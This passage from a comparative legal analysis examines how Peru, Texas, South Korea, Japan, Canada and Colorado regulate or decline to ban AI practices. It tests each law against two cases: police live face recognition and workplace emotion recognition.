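CELE also criticises the clause on mass surveillance because it could allow such surveillance wherever a law authorises it. That worry is fair, since Congress, as CELE notes, has repeatedly passed surveillance laws that may not be compatible with human rights standards. But the clause also bans surveillance with a disproportionate impact, even when a law authorises it, and a court could use that ban against such a law.

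Under the exceptions, police may use live biometric identification in preliminary investigations of serious crimes, including murder, kidnapping, aggravated robbery, extortion, money laundering, drug trafficking, illegal mining and offences against public administration. CELE objects that the decree requires neither a judge's approval nor independent supervision, and that police could use the exceptions to identify people at protests.

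Simple theft is not on this list, so scanning a town square for people wanted for it is probably illegal in Peru, as it is in the EU. But the listed property crimes are only examples, introduced by "such as", so the police might argue that a series of burglaries is serious enough. The ban covers live identification "for the categorisation" of people, so the police could also claim that checking faces against a list falls outside it, because this identifies people without categorising them. CELE treats the clause as a general ban on live identification, which is probably what the drafters meant.

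Peru allows emotion recognition at work but classes it as high-risk. Its decree copies the EU's ban almost word for word, including the exception for medical and safety reasons, but places it in Article 24, the list of high-risk uses. CELE counts this among the practices that Peru does not expressly regulate, perhaps because the sentence covering it comes at the end of an item about health care. An employer using such software would have to tell staff in advance what it does, but this duty generally starts only in September 2027 for workplace uses. An impact assessment is voluntary for private companies.

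The decree exempts personal use. It also exempts systems used for defence and national security, but only if they respect principles such as non-discrimination, proportionality and accountability. The EU's exemption for these fields has no such condition.

Peru has no fines specifically for breaking its bans. The government's digital secretariat can request information, issue recommendations and refer cases to bodies with power to punish, such as the data protection authority. Anyone can report a banned use online. A bill published by Peru's Congress would make breaches of the law and its regulation punishable under the rules of each sector. Until such a bill passes, a company that runs a banned system risks a penalty only if it also breaks another law.

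### Texas

Texas's act began as HB 1709, a bill that state representative Giovanni Capriglione introduced on 23 December 2024. The bill, titled the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, included a chapter called "Prohibited uses and unacceptable risk". Its first ban covered "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness", exactly as in Article 5. Others covered social scoring by anybody, biometric categorisation and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities. An earlier draft also banned inferring people's emotions without their express consent.

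Little of this survived in HB 149, the version that became law. The governor signed it on 22 June 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Bill (HB 149)*, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Some of its headings match the EU's, but the conditions in the final text, in the Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code*, make the Texas bans far narrower. Law360's legal commentary *Unique Aspects Of Texas' Approach To AI Regulation* nevertheless calls them consistent with the EU's framework of prohibited uses.

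The ban on manipulation now covers only systems developed or deployed with the intent to incite self-harm, violence or crime. A company whose chatbot encourages a depressed user to hurt himself would not break the ban if it did not intend this. The general bans on discrimination and on violating constitutional rights also require intent, and the constitutional rights ban applies only if violating those rights is the developer's or deployer's "sole intent".

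Of Texas's bans, the one on social scoring is closest to the EU's. It copies Article 5(1)(c) in banning scores that lead to bad treatment in an unrelated context, or to unjustified or disproportionate treatment, and it also bans scores that infringe any legal right. But like the ban in Brazil's bill, it binds only government bodies, and Texas does not count public universities or hospital districts as government.

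The act also bans AI systems built or distributed solely to produce child sexual abuse material or illegal sexual deepfakes. Texas adopted this ban before the EU added its own. HB 1709 would have covered any system "capable of producing" such material. The final text allows general image generators without filters, which the EU's 2026 amendment bans. Texas goes further than the EU on chatbots by banning those that developers intentionally design to describe sexual conduct while posing as a child.

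Texas bars government bodies from using AI to identify a specific person from biometric data without consent if gathering the data would infringe that person's rights, but its definition of biometric data excludes photographs, video and any data generated from them. Face recognition works from photographs and video, so the police can use it to scan a town square for thieves without breaking this ban. A Texas city could not pass an ordinance forbidding its own police to do this, as San Francisco did, because the act overrides local rules on the use of AI.

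The act has no clause on emotion recognition, so the employer's webcams are legal under it. The state's older biometric privacy law requires consent to capture a record of "face geometry" for commercial purposes, which might apply to some emotion software. In 2025 the Texas Legislature added exceptions to that law for AI systems that detect or investigate illegal activity. A shopping mall looking for shoplifters could rely on these exceptions.

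Only the Texas attorney general can sue under the act, and must first give the offender 60 days' notice. Anyone who fixes the violation within that time and documents the fix avoids a lawsuit. Otherwise the penalty is $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation that could have been fixed and $80,000 to $200,000 for one that could not, plus up to $40,000 a day if it continues. Developers are not liable when somebody else misuses their system, and they have a defence if they discover the violation through their own testing. The penalties are much smaller than the EU's, but Kazakhstan and Peru have no penalties attached specifically to their bans.

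The governor's support was conditional. In a statement filed with the Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (2025), he wrote that he would tell agencies to protect the state's federal funding if federal law prohibited states from enforcing AI rules. The bans might then remain law but go unenforced.

### Pending bills in Latin America

Several Latin American countries besides Brazil were still debating general AI bills in June 2026, according to CELE, including Argentina, Chile (Boletín 16821-19), Colombia, Costa Rica and Ecuador. El Salvador had enacted a law to promote AI but had not yet issued the regulations for it.

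## Laws and bills without a ban list: South Korea, Japan, Canada and Colorado

South Korea, Japan and Colorado have passed AI laws that ban no practice outright, and Canada's government proposed a similar bill, which lapsed. The Korean, Canadian and Colorado texts put extra duties on certain systems, while Japan's law relies on guidance. None of them would stop either test case, although a separate Colorado law restricts the police.

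| | Status of the AI text | Live police search for people wanted for simple theft | Emotion recognition at work |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | In force since 22 January 2026, with most fines suspended | Allowed, as a high-impact use | Allowed, and high-impact only if it affects decisions about staff |
| Japan | Fully in force since 1 September 2025 | Allowed | Allowed |
| Canada | Lapsed in January 2025 | Not banned, and the federal police were exempt | Not banned, but high-impact under proposed amendments |
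| Colorado | Replaced before it took effect; the new law starts on 1 January 2027 | Outside both AI laws, but a 2022 police statute restricts it | Allowed, with duties if it affects decisions about staff |

### South Korea's duties for high-impact systems

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024. Like the EU AI Act, it has risk tiers and makes companies label AI-generated content, but it bans no AI use, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act* points out. The amended version that the government promulgated two days before the Act took effect still has no article on prohibited practices.

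High-impact AI is the Korean counterpart of the EU's high-risk class. Under Article 2 of the *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (CSET translation, 2025), a system is high-impact only if it could significantly affect human life, safety or fundamental rights and also operates in a listed field. The fields include drinking water, nuclear plants, medical devices, hiring, loans, the assessment of school pupils and the use of biometric data in criminal investigations. The government can add others by decree.

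Companies must check in advance whether their system is high-impact, and they can ask the Ministry of Science and ICT to confirm whether it is. If the system is high-impact, they must tell users that AI is involved, manage its risks, explain its results as far as the technology allows, protect users, keep a human in charge and keep records. They need only "endeavor" to assess its effect on fundamental rights, though government buyers must give priority to products with such an assessment.

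South Korea's maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000. According to Cooley (2026), a law firm, the ministry can impose it on companies that fail to notify users, fail to appoint a domestic representative, refuse an inspection or ignore a corrective order. The ministry can therefore fine a company for leaving a high-impact system without human supervision only if the company ignores an order to correct this. The EU's maximum fine for a banned practice is about 2,000 times as high. Lee (2026), in *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, argues that the Korean fine would mean little to most medium-sized and large companies. The ministry's power to suspend a service that threatens safety is probably the stronger deterrent.

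The ministry will not impose these fines or investigate companies for at least the first year, except in cases of serious harm such as deaths or human rights violations, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. The ministry's documents describe the intended effect as "identical to a regulatory moratorium", IAPP reported.

It is also unclear which systems the duties cover. According to *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026), the government believed when the Act took effect that no domestic service was high-impact, because it reserved the class for fully automated systems such as future self-driving cars. Article 2 does not require full automation. Ten months later, the lawyer Kang Ji-won was still asking whether the class includes software that sets insurance premiums, and how much an AI score must influence a human decision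 before the system counts as high-impact, according to *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* (Kim, 2026).

South Korean police could scan a town square for people wanted for simple theft without breaking the AI Basic Act. The Act lists biometric analysis for investigations and arrests as high-impact, but it does not limit this use to particular offences or require a judge's approval. Its duties bind "AI business operators", which the Future of Privacy Forum thinks includes government agencies only in a business-related context, so the duties may fall mainly on the supplier. *Research on AI Policy and Issues in key Areas in South Korea* (Chang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that the police were already developing or using intelligent CCTV, crime prediction and automated tracking.

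The employer with webcams is in a similar position. Chang and colleagues list emotion recognition among the uses whose status is unclear. Software whose scores help decide promotions is probably high-impact, because the list covers evaluations that significantly affect a person's rights, "such as employment". A chart of the team's mood that nobody uses for such decisions probably isn't.

The employer might escape the duties in either case. Kang warned that a bank that screens loan applicants with its own AI could claim that it provides loans rather than AI and so is not an operator. An employer that monitors only its own staff has a stronger argument, because it doesn't provide them with a service.

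### Why South Korea left out bans

At least one earlier Korean bill included a prohibited class of AI. National Assembly member Ahn Cheol-soo proposed it in August 2023, and it lapsed when the assembly's term ended in May 2024. The bill that the science ministry favoured at the time started from the principle "permit first, regulate later". The National Human Rights Commission, an independent state body, asked the assembly to drop that principle and add safeguards against rights violations and discrimination. The ministry dropped the principle but, according to Chang and colleagues, did not add the stricter duties that civil society groups wanted.

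The next assembly merged 19 bills into one after two subcommittee meetings. Civil society groups wanted the bill to specify which systems are prohibited. The government replied that only the EU had such bans and that they could hold back industry. The first reason is now out of date, since Vietnam, Kazakhstan, Peru and Texas brought bans into force in early 2026. The groups also submitted their own bill on 3 December 2024, too late to influence the text. In the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *AI Governance and Information Rights* (2026), Chang Yeo-kyeong, who runs the Institute for Digital Rights, blamed the process, saying that a ministry devoted to technology and industry had led the drafting and shut out civil society.

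The debate resumed in late 2025 over the enforcement decree, which fills in the Act's details. The Human Rights Commission asked the ministry to at least classify emotion recognition in workplaces and schools as high-impact, because other countries prohibit it as a threat to human dignity. It also objected that the draft would let the national police chief exempt systems from the Act by designating them as national security AI. About 15 trade unions and rights groups supported the Commission on both points in a joint statement, *The government must accept the National Human Rights Commission of Korea's recommendations* (2025).

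Industry representatives, by contrast, called for a grace period of two to three years at a parliamentary hearing reported in Asia Economy's *Now is the Korean AI Golden Time*. In a survey that Lee cites, 98% of 101 AI start-ups did not feel ready to comply. The ministry kept the decree largely as drafted. It refused to suspend companies' obligations but promised flexible enforcement, according to Yoo (2025) in *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*.

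Members of the assembly proposed nine amendments to the Act between 22 June and 3 August 2026. None would ban a practice, judging by the summaries in Ahn (2026), *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*. The most relevant, from Jeon Jong-deok of the small Progressive Party, would class AI as high-impact if it strongly influences decisions on job assignments, workloads or personnel management. That would cover an employer who uses emotion scores to assign shifts, but it wouldn't prohibit using the scores.

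### Japan's reliance on guidance

Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act in May 2025. It has no bans, risk tiers or penalties, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparative table*. When misuse of AI infringes people's rights, the government can study the case and advise the companies involved. Companies have a duty to cooperate, but the only sanction for refusing is bad publicity, which the Forum calls "name and shame".

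If a company sold an app for digitally undressing people in photographs, the Act would let the government investigate, advise the company to stop and tell the public about it. To punish anyone, prosecutors would need another law, such as the criminal law on obscenity or defamation.

An expert panel that advised Japan's government in February 2025 favoured relying on existing laws and voluntary measures, with new regulation only where these were not enough. The upper house, the House of Councillors, took a similar view in its resolution on the bill, *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律案に対する附帯決議*. It made human dignity the basic premise for AI development and use, but also asked the government to give full weight to the benefits of wider adoption, and not only to minimise risk. An outright ban would prevent the government from weighing benefits against risks in this way. The government could still discourage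 social scoring or emotion recognition in its non-binding guidelines.

The Act does not stop the Japanese police from scanning the square or the employer from using the webcams. It does not require either to register the system or assess its risks. Japan's data protection law still requires the employer to specify why it collects footage of identifiable staff, but this requirement does not ban the employer from inferring their emotions.

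### Canada's proposed crimes

Canada's government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) in June 2022 as part of Bill C-27, which also dealt with privacy. The bill died in January 2025, when prorogation ended the session of Parliament. AIDA would have put duties on "high-impact" systems, a term South Korea later used. The Korean Act also shares AIDA's distinction between developers and deployers, according to an analysis from NYCU, a Taiwanese university.

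AIDA had no ban list, but it would have created three general crimes.

- Using personal information to build or run an AI system while knowing or believing that somebody had obtained it illegally.
- Making a system available while knowing that it was likely to cause serious physical or psychological harm or substantial damage to property, or being reckless about this, if the harm then occurred.
- Making a system available with intent to defraud the public and cause substantial economic loss to an individual, if the loss then occurred.

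A company that kept offering a chatbot after learning that it encouraged self-harm could have committed the second crime once a user harmed themselves. To enforce the EU's ban on harmful manipulation, an authority has to show a manipulative technique, which AIDA did not require, but it can act before anyone is injured and without proving what the company knew. A landlord who rejected tenants because of their social media posts would probably have committed none of the three crimes, since being turned down for a flat rarely causes serious psychological injury.

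Under Canada's bill, a company could have faced a fine of up to C$25 million or 5% of its worldwide revenue, whichever was greater, and individuals could have gone to prison for almost five years. The responsible minister could also have ordered a company to stop using a high-impact system that created a serious risk of imminent harm, in effect banning that one system.

AIDA would not have stopped the search in the town square. It exempted federal institutions, including the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. It did not exempt local police, but amendments that the government proposed in 2023 would have classed AI that assists the police as high-impact, which would have left it legal. The amendments would have done the same for biometric systems that assess a person's "behaviour or state of mind", including the employer's webcams.

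Canada had passed no general AI law to replace the bill by the end of 2025. Evan Solomon, who became the country's first AI minister in May of that year, said the government would put less emphasis on regulation. A 2023 voluntary code for developers of generative AI remained in place.

### Colorado's duty of care and its repeal

Colorado's SB 24-205, passed in 2024, targeted algorithmic discrimination rather than particular practices. It required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to protect people from unlawful unequal treatment or impact on grounds such as race, sex or disability. It applied to systems with a substantial role in decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, loans and health care. An employer could have used software to rank applicants, but if the software kept marking down older people, the employer would have had to show it had taken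 reasonable care to prevent this. The law also required risk management programmes, impact assessments, notices and a right to appeal, according to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026).

None of this took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed the law with reservations, and in 2025 the legislature postponed it from February to June 2026. The AI company xAI challenged it in court, and the US Department of Justice joined the case on xAI's side on 24 April 2026. According to LawFuel, this was the first time the federal government had tried to strike down a state AI law. On 27 April a judge suspended enforcement. The legislature passed a replacement, SB 26-189, by 57 votes to 6 in the House and 34 to 1 in the Senate, and Polis signed it on 14 May.

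The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027, unless xAI's challenge delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Where an automated tool "materially influences" an important decision about somebody, the company must meet rules on transparency, documentation and consumer rights. The new law drops the old one's duty of care and annual impact assessments. Only the attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*.

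Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the change to worries about overregulation and mentions the EU's decision to postpone parts of its own Act as a sign of the same worries. EPIC (2026), a US privacy group, criticised the legislature for removing important safety and testing requirements.

Neither Colorado law covers the search in the town square, because identifying a suspect is not one of the listed kinds of decision. But a separate 2022 statute, SB 22-113, forbids the police to use real-time face recognition to identify people unless they meet one of several conditions, such as having a warrant. The employer may use the webcams, but the new law's duties apply if the emotion scores materially influence a decision to dismiss somebody. Those duties probably don't apply if the employer only watches the scores.

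### Does existing law suffice?

The South Korean government's AI strategy committee decided in November 2026 that ministries should amend the AI Basic Act or other existing laws before proposing new ones, as Kim (2026) reported in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*. The committee had counted 477 bills mentioning AI in about 29 months, compared with 170 in the whole previous four-year term. It allowed for quick legislation if misuse of AI comes to threaten people's lives, safety or basic rights and existing law cannot deal with it. That exception could allow a ban, but only after the danger had become real.

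Existing law covers some of the practices on the EU's list. South Korea punishes people who make sexual deepfakes and, since 2024, people who view them. But these offences target individuals, whereas the EU's 2026 ban also applies to companies that supply image tools without adequate safeguards. Lee gives the example of Grok, xAI's chatbot, which in January 2026 could turn ordinary photos into sexually explicit ones. The AI Basic Act would have required xAI only to label the results, with a fine of up to 30 million won if it didn't.

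Canadian regulators applied existing privacy law to face scraping, without an AI act. In 2021 the federal privacy commissioner and three provincial ones found that Clearview AI, a US company, had broken the law by collecting billions of face images from the internet for a search tool used by police. Clearview rejected the finding, and the federal commissioner had no power to fine it. Since the practice was already illegal, a ban would have added little without stronger enforcement.

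Emotion recognition at work is a harder case for people who argue that existing law is enough, because no general statute in these four jurisdictions clearly forbids it. Discrimination law might help a worker with facial paralysis if the software rates her as unfriendly and she loses a promotion. But she would have to find out about the score and prove that it affected the decision. Her colleagues would have no claim merely because the software monitored them.

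The argument that regulation hinders innovation is stronger against long lists of duties than against bans. Kim and Omaar (2025) argue in *통합적 접근의 명암* that South Korea's labelling rules, computing thresholds and high-impact category create paperwork without making companies properly accountable. A narrow ban on social scoring would create no paperwork for the many companies that don't do it. The main risk of a ban is that loose wording may catch useful systems, as Peck feared in Brazil, and only the legislature can correct that wording. Lawmakers can also fail to foresee a practice. The EU had to amend its list in 2026 to cover sexual deepfakes. A general offence like Canada's could have applied from the start to anyone who knowingly supplied such a tool, if a victim suffered serious psychological harm.

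Critics also say that the Korean approach deters too little. This is true of its fines, but a ban list does not solve the problem by itself. Peru's list carries no fines of its own, and the EU's had led to no announced action after about a year. A ban does certainly change what a company that follows the rules can do. A Korean employer can leave the webcams on if it meets every duty for high-impact AI, but in the EU they would be illegal regardless of what other rules it followed.
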